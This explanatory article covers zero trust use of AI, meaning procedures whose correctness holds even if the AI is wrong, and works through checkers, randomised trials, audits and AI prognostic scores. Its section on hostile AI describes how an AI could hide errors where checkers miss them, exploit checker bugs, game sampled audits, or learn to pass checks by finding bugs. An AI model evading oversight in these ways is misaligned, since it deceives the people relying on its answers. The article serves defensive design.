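# Zero trust use of AI: getting answers you can trust from an AI you do not

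## What zero trust use of AI means

Zero trust use of AI is a way of arranging work so that people can rely on the answer even if the AI that helped produce it is inaccurate. The AI supplies predictions or proposed solutions. The guarantee on the answer comes from a trusted step that does not depend on the AI, such as a lottery that assigns patients to treatments or a short program that checks a proposed solution. A good AI saves time or money, and the guarantee holds even when a bad one wastes effort.

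The name comes from Charles Fisher, a biophysicist who co-founded the clinical-trials company Unlearn.AI. In *Zero Trust AI*, Fisher (2023) defined a zero trust application of AI as one whose user can trust the solution to a problem without trusting the AI's accuracy. The solution has to hold up even if the AI is "complete garbage". He conceded that for some problems, perhaps most, nobody will find a way to do this.

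He was responding to Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained it on data that included 48 million scientific papers and advertised it as able to summarise literature and solve mathematical problems, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Users quickly got it to produce false statements in convincing scientific prose, including, Gizmodo reported, a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the public demo offline on 17 November, the third day, but the developers' notice, reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), offered the models to researchers who wanted to study them.

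Galactica gave its readers only text, so they had to search for the crushed-glass study themselves to find out whether it existed. The episode led Fisher to ask whether people can use AI in a way that cannot cause harm. His definition is narrower because it concerns whether the answer is right, and using AI can cause harm in other ways even when the answer is right.

Fisher also had a commercial interest in his argument. He was chief executive of Unlearn when he wrote the post, and became its chief scientist in September 2024. The company sells "digital twins", AI forecasts of how each participant in a trial would fare on the control treatment. Fisher's worked example is a randomised comparison of two treatments in which AI predictions sort the patients beforehand, and he then refers readers to PROCOVA, Unlearn's own method for using AI predictions in trials. His commercial interest is a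 reason to check the argument, and readers can do so without believing that Unlearn's models are good, because the argument rests on randomisation.

### The same model in two uses

Fisher's main conclusion is that the way people use an AI creates or reduces the risk, so it makes no sense to evaluate the AI apart from its use. The catalogue of his company, Unlearn, illustrates this better than his post does. Unlearn offers its forecasts for randomised trials, where they add information about the patients, and for studies where randomisation is not feasible, where they replace patients on the control treatment as a "synthetic control arm".

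Suppose a new drug has no effect, so patients average 50 on some health scale with or without it, but the AI's forecasts average 45. The study without randomisation compares the treated patients' average of 50 with the forecast average of 45, so the drug appears to add five points. Enrolling more patients does not remove this error. The randomised trial compares treated patients with real patients on the control treatment, who also average 50, so the expected difference is zero even though the AI's forecasts are too low.

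The name "zero trust AI" is therefore slightly misleading, because the guarantee belongs to a procedure rather than a model. Anyone judging a claim has to ask exactly what the guarantee covers. For example, a randomised trial gives a trustworthy answer about the average difference between two treatments, but a doctor who chooses a drug using the forecast for one patient from the same trial has no guarantee.

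If the guarantee does not depend on the model, the user can also switch to a newer model before the next study without establishing the guarantee again.

### Limited trust use

For most purposes, Fisher recommended what he called limited trust, a weaker standard than zero trust, because most developers build models that are at least fairly good. A limited trust use generally gives the right solution as long as the AI's accuracy stays within a certain range, so the AI has to be good enough for the problem but not perfect.

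For example, a bakery might order flour based on an AI's sales forecast and keep two spare sacks. It won't run out as long as the forecast is wrong by no more than two sacks. Fisher's own example of a low-stakes use is online advertising, where a badly targeted advertisement does little more than annoy someone. He thought that most everyday applications need only limited trust because they cannot do much damage, and he wanted more research on both standards as AI moves into safety-critical work.

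This seems sensible, but the user still has to know that the AI's accuracy is inside the range and notice when it leaves, which zero trust use does not require. A limited trust use is therefore only as reliable as the evidence about the AI. For example, the baker's two sacks are enough in an ordinary week but may not be in the week of a street festival, when the forecast is also most likely to fail.

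### Testing an AI until people believe it

Collecting such evidence is the usual approach to trust in AI. *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a position paper from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describes a modern form of this approach, in which assurance is a continuous process of gathering evidence about the AI component, the system around it, the setting it operates in and the way people govern it.

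A few hundred tests can support a modest claim about an AI's error rate. If an AI answers 300 randomly chosen cases without an error, a true error rate of 1% or more is hard to believe, because an AI with a 1% error rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Lower error rates take proportionally more cases to establish, so the same confidence in a rate below one in a million takes about three million cases without an error. The calculation holds only while the model stays the same and future cases resemble the tested ones.

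Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, apply the approach Fisher takes in statistics to machines that can injure people, such as vehicles and industrial plant. They cite results from 1993 showing that testing alone cannot give the assurance that safety-critical software needs. To get more assurance, engineers must look inside the AI or control how it learns, which restricts them to simpler and less capable models. Winther and Fredriksen suggest using conventional equipment that overrules the AI when necessary. Engineers then need evidence about that equipment and its independence from the AI.

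Zero trust use still requires someone to show that the lottery was random, or that the checking program is correct, and that the AI could not influence either. The approach is attractive because a lottery or a short program is far easier to examine than a large neural network. Testing the AI remains useful for choosing the model that will save the most effort, and where no trusted step exists, there may be little other evidence to rely on.

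### Zero trust in network security

The term "zero trust" comes from network security, where it means something else. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, credits it to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. Organisations used to defend the edge of their network and trust whoever was inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. Zero trust security assumes that an attacker is already inside. For every request for data or a service, the system checks who is asking, from what device, and whether they need it. Permission then covers only that session and grants only the rights the task needs. Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers who have cleared one checkpoint are all presumed safe in the departure area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as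 close as possible to the data or service it protects.

Neither idea takes trust for granted, but they protect different things. Network security controls access, and a user or program that passes the checks is trusted to some degree for a while. Zero trust in Fisher's sense protects the correctness of an answer, and the AI is never trusted. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, can log in with valid credentials, hold exactly the permissions it needs, and still add up the accounts wrongly.

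The distinction matters to buyers because vendors now sell the security version under nearly the same name. In March 2026, Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* announced "Zero Trust for AI", which applies three security principles to AI systems: verify explicitly, apply least privilege and assume breach. Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* (2026) followed with an e-book and automated checks of a customer's settings. In Alspach's *Zscaler CEO On Why Zero Trust Is The Real ‘Foundation’* (2026), the chief executive of the security firm Zscaler says that zero trust is the foundation for communication between AI agents. These products may provide excellent security, but they don't make an agent's answers correct.

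Campaigners have used the term in another sense. In August 2023, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the privacy group EPIC published "Zero Trust AI Governance", a policy framework for legislators (Accountable Tech, 2023). It is based on distrust of the AI industry and would put the burden of proof on the companies.

### Terms from statistics

Many zero trust guarantees are statistical and use terms with exact meanings. Suppose a librarian wants to know what share of 40,000 books are in the wrong place. She picks 400 at random, checks them, and finds 32 misplaced. Her figure of 8% is an estimate, a value calculated from part of the data to approximate a quantity that nobody has measured in full.

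Bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate a method would give over many repetitions. If the librarian looks only at the shelves by the entrance, where visitors muddle the books most, her estimate will tend to be too high. Checking ten times as many books there will not fix this, because more data reduces random scatter but not bias. The gloomy forecasts in the drug example did harm by introducing bias.

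A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate. For the random sample of 400 books, the margin of error, by the usual formula, is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400), or about 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 5.3% to 10.7%. The 95% refers to the method, meaning that if a hundred librarians each drew their own sample, roughly 95 of their intervals would contain the true share.

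A type I error is concluding that an effect exists when it does not. For example, a gambler might toss a coin 100 times and call it loaded if he sees fewer than 40 heads or more than 60. A fair coin fails this test about 3.5% of the time, which is his type I error rate. Power is the probability of detecting an effect that does exist. If the coin is loaded and lands heads 60% of the time, he detects it only about 46% of the time. With 400 tosses and cutoffs of 180 and 220 heads, his type I error rate is still only about 4%, but his power rises to about 98%.

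Validity means that an answer keeps its stated error rate, and efficiency is how little data, time or money a valid answer takes. For example, suppose three couriers each claim to arrive within their quoted delivery windows 95 times in 100. The first quotes four-hour windows and the second quotes twenty-minute windows. Both arrive as often as they claim, so both are valid, but the second is more efficient. The third also quotes twenty-minute windows but keeps to them only 70 times in 100, and a customer can't tell this courier from the second by looking at a single quoted window. In a zero trust use, a poor AI can make valid answers less efficient, like widening the second courier's windows to four hours, but it cannot make them invalid like the third courier's.

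Fisher makes the stronger claim that, in his trial example, using the AI never gives the researcher a wider error bar on average than running the trial without it. In general, though, zero trust use can leave someone worse off than not using the AI. They can avoid wrong answers but still lose a week checking useless proposals.

### Terms from checking

Other guarantees come from checking each answer as it arrives. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, or does so only with a stated small probability. It is complete if it accepts every right answer that comes with proper evidence. A checker that rejects every answer is sound but useless. Zero trust use relies on soundness for its guarantee, while incompleteness leads to lost answers and extra work.

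The evidence that comes with an answer is called its certificate, and it lets a simple procedure confirm the answer. Suppose an AI reports that 8,051 is not prime. If it adds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying, wherever the factors came from. The check is sound because no prime is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and complete because every non-prime whole number above 1 is such a product.

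A checker can only compare an answer with a specification, the exact statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. For example, a host might ask an AI for a wedding seating plan and check it against a list of guests who must not share a table. If the host forgot to list two feuding cousins, a plan that seats them at the same table can still pass.

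## Deciding whether a problem allows the guarantee

A problem allows zero trust use if the user can limit the chance of accepting a wrong answer without knowing how accurate the AI is. In its general form, the guarantee is:

*For every possible AI, P(the procedure accepts a wrong answer) ≤ δ.*

Here P stands for probability, and δ is a number the user chooses in advance, such as 5% or one in a million. A confidence interval counts as a wrong answer if it misses the true value.

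The guarantee takes its form from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited time. Under the definition in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), the verifier is guaranteed to accept true statements if the prover follows the rules, and to reject false ones whatever the prover does. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove a similar guarantee in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* for a person who questions a language model about a claim before deciding whether to accept it.

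A guarantee that holds for every possible AI cannot depend on how accurate the AI is. Election audits can give this kind of guarantee when the vote-counting machines may be faulty or hacked. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) describes a very simple audit, in which a lottery orders a full hand count of the paper ballots with a probability of, say, 95%. If the machines named the wrong winner, the audit has a 95% chance of correcting the result. That chance depends only on the lottery, so the guarantee holds "no matter why" the result is wrong, in the words of *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012).

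This audit saves very little work, because officials do a full count 19 times out of 20. In better audits, officials check ballots chosen at random and stop once those ballots support the reported winner strongly enough. These audits keep the same 5% limit, and officials often have to check only a small fraction of the ballots.

δ limits the chance that the procedure accepts any given wrong answer, but not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose δ is 5% and an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are wrong. The procedure may accept 45 of the wrong answers along with the 100 right ones, so about 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. Someone who needs almost all accepted answers to be right has to choose a much smaller δ or use a better AI.

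Retries also raise the chance that an error gets through. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate, a program that approves or refuses each action an AI proposes for a machine. Suppose the gate wrongly approves an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the AI keeps proposing actions until the gate approves one. If every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, an unsafe action gets through within ten tries 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), and within fifty tries 92% of the time. This can happen without hostile intent, since trying again after a refusal is normal. So δ has to cover everything that happens before the user accepts an answer, including the retries.

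### Three routes to the guarantee

The user can obtain such a guarantee in three main ways: check each answer, use a random design that balances or measures the AI's errors, or let a trusted method overrule the AI.

Checking the AI's factors of 8,051 takes much less work than finding them. The user can confirm the AI's answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. Without the AI, the user could divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would reach 83 at the 23rd division. If the AI had offered 53 × 151 instead, the user would have multiplied the two numbers, got 8,003 and rejected the answer. As long as the user multiplies correctly, δ is zero for every possible AI.

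Now suppose the same AI reports that 8,051 is prime. This is false, but the user has no factors to multiply and has to start dividing. If the AI correctly reports that 8,053 is prime, the user still has to try all 24 primes up to 89 to confirm it by division, because any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. That is the same work as without the AI. To make its claim easier to check, the AI would have to add a certificate, and certificates for primes exist.

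Many problems are lopsided in this way. An AI can prove that a program has a bug by supplying an input that crashes it, but it can't prove that the program has no bugs just by saying so. It often helps to rephrase the request so that the AI has to produce something the user can check.

A random design is useful when checking every case is impractical and the user only wants an average, a total or a share. In a clinical trial, random assignment balances the AI's errors between the treatment groups. If an AI has labelled a large set of records, the analyst can use a random sample of true labels to estimate the AI's average error and subtract it. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the resulting confidence intervals are valid however good or bad the predictions are.

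*Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) gives a small example of overruling. To find a name in a sorted list of a million, a computer normally looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. This takes about 20 comparisons. If an AI guesses the name's position, the computer can start there instead, move towards the name in growing steps until it passes it, and then search that stretch by halving. The number of comparisons is at most about twice the base-2 logarithm of the guess's error, so a guess that is 16 places off takes about 8. The search still finds the name when the guess is almost a million places off, but it takes about 40 comparisons, twice as many as without the guess.

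Engineers do something similar with machines. In the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies to deep learning, a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee runs the machine. A monitor checks for danger and, when necessary, switches to a simple controller that engineers have designed to keep the machine safe. The guarantee covers safety but not how well the machine does its job.

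### Four conditions

All three routes need an exact question, an affordable trusted step, protection of that step from the AI, and an acceptable fallback.

If the question is not exact, the procedure can give a reliable answer to a different question from the one intended. For example, a hospital might want an AI to draw up a fair rota. A program can check that no nurse works more than two weekends a month, but the nurses may still think the rota is unfair. Zhang and colleagues exclude personal preferences, creative work and contested judgements from their guarantee because these have no agreed truth to check against. They also warn that a formal statement can pass a check without matching the original claim in ordinary language, and that a quotation can match its source even if the source is wrong.

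The trusted step also has to be practical to carry out. Zhang and colleagues discuss a conference organiser checking an AI's schedule for conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, and checks requirements drawn at random. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule fails one, each draw has a 1% chance of finding it. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake needs 299 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting such a schedule below 5%. One who checks correctly 90% of the time needs more than 300, but the organiser in their example has time for only 20.

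Random sampling is good for estimating how common errors are, but very inefficient for showing that there are none. Here, a careful organiser could find every conflict by going through the whole list once, with 100 checks.

When no practical check exists, a second AI can do the checking, but it may be unreliable on hard questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that a language model's verdicts fall to near chance when the questions approach the limit of its own competence. Zhang and colleagues give figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, accepting 74% of the right ones, but it also accepted 37% of the wrong ones. Newer models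 may well be better checkers, but relying on them is still limited trust, because the guarantee depends on their accuracy.

The AI must not influence the trusted step, but it can do so by accident. Song and colleagues tested models trained on the same labelled records that analysts later use to measure the models' errors. Such a model fits those records unusually well, so its errors look smaller than they are. In one test on US housing data, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time for two of the quantities estimated. When the researchers trained the model on separate records, the intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time.

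People can undermine a trusted step too. *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) describes a surgical trial that at first kept the random assignments in sealed envelopes at each hospital. The new operation probably needed a longer anaesthetic, which made it less suitable for frail patients. One clinician's patients had a median age of 33 in the group that received the new operation and 69 in the other. Records showed that clinicians had skipped some envelopes and used others out of order. The imbalance disappeared when clinicians had to telephone a central office for each assignment.

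The lottery in that trial was sound, but people could find out the result too early. To prevent this, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, advises that whoever enrols patients should not know the next assignment. An AI that helps select patients should not know it either. Flaws in the lottery matter as well. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, trials with an inadequate or unclear method of generating the random sequence exaggerate treatment effects by about 7% on average.

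Finally, the user needs something acceptable to fall back on after rejecting the AI's help. In Fisher's trial this is easy, because the worst outcome is the answer the researcher would have had without the AI. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a simple controller that can land it. Without an acceptable fallback, people under pressure will probably use the rejected answer anyway.

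The planned fallback can also fail in practice. An election audit falls back on a full hand count, which is worthless if someone has lost or altered the ballots. About three quarters of American voters used systems with paper records in the 2016 presidential election, but Bernhard and colleagues found that no state had adequate rules for keeping those records intact.

### Inaccurate AI and hostile AI

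A hostile AI, or one whose owner is hostile, may put its mistakes where the trusted step will miss them, while the mistakes of an AI that is only inaccurate don't depend on how the user will catch them.

A sound checker protects against both inaccurate and hostile AIs, because its verdict does not depend on where the answer came from. Real checkers can contain bugs, however, and a hostile AI can search for them, while an inaccurate one would find them only by luck. Developers can unintentionally create the same problem, because training a model to pass a check rewards it for finding bugs as well as right answers.

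Zhang and colleagues point out that an AI can give accurate responses but present them in a way that makes them harder for a person to check correctly. To have a guarantee against a hostile AI, the user needs a limit on the human checker's mistakes that holds however the material is presented, not just an average success rate from ordinary use.

Statistical guarantees need more protection, because they can fail if the AI can identify which of its answers will be checked. Suppose a company uses an AI to approve or refuse 10,000 invoices, and an auditor checks 200 of its decisions at random. If the AI is merely inaccurate and gets 30% of them wrong, the auditor will find about 60 errors. If the AI can identify the 200 invoices in advance, it can decide those correctly and approve false invoices among the rest. The auditor will then find no errors, and a larger sample will not help if the AI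 can identify those invoices too.

The remedy is to make the AI's answers final before anyone draws the sample. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study audits in which the auditor does not trust a model's owner. They assume that the auditor collects the test data after training has finished and that nobody changes the model afterwards, so the owner cannot prepare it for those cases. If a program generates the test cases, the two sides can take its random starting value from a public event that neither controls, such as a lottery draw. In a clinical trial, researchers can likewise record the AI's predictions before assigning patients.

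Overruling can also work against a hostile AI, but the gate has to be stricter. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that fixes the complete set of approved actions before the AI chooses one. If the probability that this set contains any unsafe action is at most 5%, so is the probability that the AI carries out an unsafe action. This holds even if the AI knows the machine's exact state and every error in its sensors, provided the AI has no other way to control the machine. Retries don't weaken the guarantee, because the set already includes every action the AI could choose.

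The limit applies to each decision, so the risks add up. To keep the total risk at 5% over 100 decisions, the gate can allow only 0.05% per decision. The safe controller also has to work when the gate refuses a proposal, and the engineers' remaining doubt about that adds to the total.

### A decision procedure

Someone who wants to know whether a problem allows the guarantee can go through these steps:

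1. Write down exactly what a correct answer must satisfy. If nobody can do this, the problem does not allow the guarantee.
2. Look for an affordable way to check each answer without relying on an AI.
3. If there is none, ask whether an average, a total or a share would be enough, and whether someone can assign or sample the cases at random.
4. If that fails too, look for a trusted method that can take over from the AI in time.
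5. Find every way in which the AI could see or change the trusted step, and decide whether it might be hostile.
6. Decide what to do if the procedure rejects the AI's help.

If steps 2 to 4 do not identify a trusted step, or if nobody can protect that step or provide a fallback, limited trust is the best available option. The table applies the procedure to eight problems.

| Problem | Trusted step | What the user can rely on |
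|---|---|---|
| Find the factors of a large number | Multiplication | Every accepted factorisation |
| Find out which of two drugs works better on average | Random assignment of patients | The stated error rate for the average difference |
| Keep a warehouse robot from hitting people | A monitor and a simple braking controller | Safety under the conditions the engineers analysed |
| Confirm that a court decision exists | The court's own records | The decision's existence and wording |
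| Estimate how many relevant documents an AI missed in a lawsuit | A random sample that lawyers read | The approximate number missed |
| Diagnose one patient with no later test | None | Only the evidence about the AI |
| Predict a drug's effect after ten years from a one-year trial | None before the decision | Only the evidence about the AI and its assumptions |
| Advise a client whether to settle a lawsuit | None for the advice as a whole | Only the parts someone can check |

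The lawsuit with missed documents shows how much the exact question matters. Suppose an AI marks 100,000 documents as irrelevant, and lawyers read a random 1,500 of them without finding a relevant one. They can be 95% confident that the AI missed no more than about 200 relevant documents (0.998^1500 ≈ 0.05). This may be enough for a court that wants a reasonable search, but it doesn't help a client who fears that the AI missed one particular letter.

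Whether a diagnosis allows the guarantee depends on what happens next. If every patient whom the AI suspects of having cancer has a biopsy before treatment, the biopsy checks the AI's positive results. Patients whom the AI declares healthy get no such check, so they are like the user who is told only that 8,051 is prime. The hospital can thoroughly test a random sample of these patients to estimate how many cancers the AI misses, but a patient outside the sample still does not know whether her own result is right.

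A long-range forecast may answer an exact question that events will eventually settle, but the user has to decide before then. For medical studies, Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, propose checking whether the analysis still contains a randomised comparison for the exact question. A one-year trial contains one for the first year but not for the tenth. To estimate the drug's effect in the tenth year, researchers have to assume that patients outside the trial show how the trial's own patients would have fared without the drug. Yang and colleagues accept such an analysis as supporting evidence at best, however sophisticated the AI.

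Open-ended advice fails at the first step, because nobody can state exactly what makes it correct. A lawyer can still check parts of it, by searching the court's records for the decisions the AI cites and using a calendar and the court's rules to work out whether the client still has time to appeal. But whether the client should settle also depends on how much risk she can bear and how badly she wants the dispute to end, so the AI's advice on settling is only one opinion among others.

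## Comparing two treatments with the help of AI predictions

In a randomised trial of two treatments, researchers trust the random assignment of patients and the measurement of their outcomes. The AI predicts each patient's outcome using only data recorded before treatment. This prediction, called a prognostic score, can make the comparison more precise.

Researchers used such scores long before modern AI. The Framingham score, for example, which statisticians derived from a large community study, expresses a person's risk of heart disease as one number. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, turned this practice into a general method, which Unlearn later named PROCOVA, for prognostic covariate adjustment. All five authors, including Fisher, worked at Unlearn.

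### The procedure in order

PROCOVA and Fisher's version of the trial follow nearly the same steps:

1. Train a model on the records of past patients, usually people who received a placebo or the standard treatment.
2. Test the model on other past patients who resemble those in the planned trial, and measure how closely its predictions track their real outcomes.
3. Lock the model, and write its exact version and the planned analysis into the trial's protocol.
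4. Score each new patient using only baseline data, meaning data recorded before the lottery.
5. Assign the patients to treatments at random.
6. Measure the real outcomes.
7. Compare the treatments, either among patients with similar scores or with a regression that includes the score.

Poor records or a badly chosen model in the first two steps affect only the precision of the answer.

Locking the model stops researchers from trying several and keeping the one that makes the drug look best. *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (Ross, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2024) extends PROCOVA to outcomes that doctors measure at several visits. It requires the protocol to record the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and any settings that affect the scores.

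In Fisher's version, the scores must come before the lottery, because researchers run a separate lottery within each group of similar patients. With regression, the developers can compute the scores after the lottery. Ross and colleagues allow this provided that the developers receive only baseline data and don't learn who got which treatment until they have delivered the scores.

The score must use only baseline data, because later measurements can hide the treatment's effect. Suppose a drug raises every patient's outcome by 10 points within four weeks and has no further effect. If the score includes a measurement from week four, a treated and an untreated patient with the same score will finish the trial with the same outcome. Comparing patients with equal scores then shows no effect, although the true effect is 10 points. The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials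 for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), guidance from the US drug regulator, repeats an international warning against adjusting for anything measured after randomisation, because the treatment could have affected it.

### Why a nonsense score adds no bias

The table describes an imaginary trial with four patients. It lists how many points each would gain on treatment A and on treatment B. In a real trial, nobody could see both columns, because each patient receives only one treatment.

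| Patient | Gain on A | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 |
| Carla | 8 | 4 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |

The true average effect of choosing A over B is 2 points. Suppose a nonsense AI matches Ana with Carla and Ben with Dev as similar. In each pair, a coin toss decides who gets A. The two tosses have four equally likely outcomes, which give estimated effects of 4, 2.5, 1.5 and 0 points. These estimates average 2 points, the same as the true effect.

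If the AI pairs Ana with Ben and Carla with Dev instead, the possible estimates are 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5, which also average 2. Without AI, the researchers would randomly assign two of the four patients to A. There are six ways to do that, and the six estimates again average 2.

The same reasoning works for any number of patients and any grouping:

- The AI forms the groups before the lottery, so the grouping cannot depend on who gets which treatment.
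- Within a group, every patient has the same chance of receiving A. Over all possible lotteries, the patients who receive A therefore average what the whole group would have averaged on A. The same is true for B.
- The expected difference between A and B within a group is therefore the true average effect in that group.
- If the researchers weight each group by its number of patients, the groups' effects add up to the true average effect in the whole trial.

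This argument holds whatever the AI's reason for putting a patient in a particular group, even if it sorted the patients by the spelling of their names.

The last step should weight each group's difference by the group's size. Fisher takes a simple average of the differences, which is correct only if the groups are equally large. Suppose A beats B by 30 points among 100 likely responders and by 10 points among 300 likely non-responders. The true average effect is 15 points, but the simple average is 20. Using the simple average lets the AI influence the answer through the number of patients it puts in each group.

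The answer is also an average over the patients who enter the trial. Yang and colleagues warn that if an AI helps recruit the people most likely to respond, the trial gives a biased estimate for the wider population unless the analysis accounts for how the AI selected them.

### A trial with 400 patients

Fisher gives no numbers for his example, so we will assume a trial of 400 patients. The AI labels 200 as likely responders and 200 as likely non-responders. In each group, a lottery gives treatment A to 100 patients and treatment B to the other 100. The table shows the expected response rates if the AI is useful and if it is useless.

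| AI | Group | Response on A | Response on B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Likely responders | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Useful | Likely non-responders | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Useless | Likely responders | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Useless | Likely non-responders | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

The effect is 20 points every time, but the standard error changes. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For one group, it is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100), where p₁ and p₂ are the response rates on A and B. With the useful AI, this gives 6.3 points for the likely responders and 5.5 for the likely non-responders. The average of the two groups' differences between A and B has a standard error of ½ × √(6.3² + 5.5²), or about 4.2 points.

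With the useless AI, the standard error is 6.9 points in each group and about 4.9 for the average. A trial without the AI has 200 patients on each treatment and a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200), which is also about 4.9 points. If the estimate were 20 points, the 95% interval would run from about 12 to 28 with the useful AI, and from about 10 to 30 with the useless AI or no AI. The researchers would need about 540 patients to get a standard error of 4.2 without the AI.

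An ordinary lottery can, by bad luck, give one treatment more of the likely responders. The useful AI helps because separate lotteries within its groups prevent this. Even if the AI reversed its labels, calling the sickest patients likely responders and the healthiest ones likely non-responders, the groups would be just as distinct and the standard error would still be 4.2 points.

The researchers also have to keep the groups in the analysis. If they pool all 400 patients and use the ordinary formula, they will report a standard error of about 4.9 points even though the AI was useful. The FDA notes that ignoring such groups tends to overstate the uncertainty. The answer is still valid, but the reported error doesn't reflect the precision gained from the AI.

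Fisher's claim that a useless AI leaves the researcher with the same answer is true of the expected value, but not of the result of a single trial. The AI's groups change how the lottery can assign patients to treatments, so even a useless AI could change a trial's result from 17 points to 24. In the four-patient trial, no single lottery gave the true value of 2.

### When the measure itself changes

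The guarantee in this example covers the difference between two response rates. Medical researchers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the share of patients who respond divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio is one treatment's odds divided by the other's.

With the useful AI, the odds ratio is about 2.7 among the likely responders (80% against 60%) and 3.9 among the likely non-responders (30% against 10%). For all patients together (55% against 35%), it is about 2.3. With the useless AI, it is 2.3 in both groups. So the odds ratios within the AI's groups depend on how good the AI is, even in an enormous trial.

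The FDA's guidance has a more striking example, in which the odds ratio is 8.0 in each of two subgroups but 4.8 in the whole population. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects, and the FDA wants companies to choose in advance which one to estimate. To estimate the effect in the whole population, companies can fit a model to the trial's results, use it to predict every patient's chance of responding on each treatment, average the chances for each treatment, and compare the two averages. The AI score can be an input to that model, and the effect being estimated is the same whether the score is good or bad.

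### Adjusting for the score by regression

Sorting patients into two groups throws away information, because a patient who barely counts as a likely responder is in the same group as one who is almost certain to respond. Regression uses the exact score. In its simplest form, the model for a measured outcome such as a memory test is:

*outcome = a + τ × treatment + b × score + error*

Treatment is 1 for patients on the new drug and 0 for the others. The number the researchers want is τ, the effect of the drug. When they fit the model by least squares, the usual method, the estimate of τ works out as:

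*τ = (difference in average outcomes) − b × (difference in average scores)*

Suppose the treated patients average 54 points at the end of the trial and the control patients 50. The treated patients also started with a higher average, 47 against 45, because the lottery happened to put slightly healthier people in their group. If b is 0.5, the regression subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1 point from the difference of 4, so the estimated effect is 3 points.

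The researchers estimate b from the trial's own outcomes, which protects them from a bad AI. If the scores are unrelated to the outcomes, b comes out close to zero and the correction almost disappears. If every score is 5 points too low, both averages fall by 5 and their difference does not change. If higher scores are associated with worse outcomes, b is negative.

The correction adds no bias because the difference in average scores is pure luck. The scores depend only on baseline data, so over all possible lotteries they average the same in both treatment groups. Schuler and colleagues' appendix contains a more general version of this argument. In a large trial, nearly every practical estimate of the effect equals the plain difference in averages plus a correction, which is built from terms of the form (W − π) × h(X). Here W is 1 if a patient receives the new drug and 0 otherwise, π is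 the probability of receiving it, X is the patient's baseline data and h is any function of those data. The lottery takes no account of X, so:

*E[(W − π) × h(X)] = E[W − π] × E[h(X)] = 0 × E[h(X)] = 0*

E stands for the expected value. The whole AI is inside h, and the lottery multiplies it by something that averages zero.

Because the researchers estimate b from the same patients, the regression estimate is only approximately unbiased. The bias shrinks as the trial grows, so it matters mainly in small trials.

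Schuler and colleagues' full model also includes baseline measurements, such as age and blood pressure, and lets the slope b differ between the two treatments. They use a sandwich estimator, which gives correct error bars in large trials even if the true relationship between score and outcome is not a straight line. The FDA also accepts regression on baseline data for estimating the average effect, even when the model fits the data poorly.

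### How the gain depends on the score

If the two treatment groups are equally large and their outcomes are equally scattered, the gain follows a simple rule:

*variance with the score = (1 − r²) × variance without it*

Variance is the square of the standard error. The correlation between the scores and the real outcomes, r, is 0 if there is no relationship, 1 if the relationship is perfect, and −1 if it is perfectly reversed. The table applies the rule to a trial of 400 patients.

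| Correlation (r) | Variance | Width of the interval | Size of an unadjusted trial with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 400 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% | 440 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 533 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% | 784 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% | 2,105 |

A moderately good AI therefore helps less than one might hope. A correlation of 0.3 makes the interval only 5% narrower.

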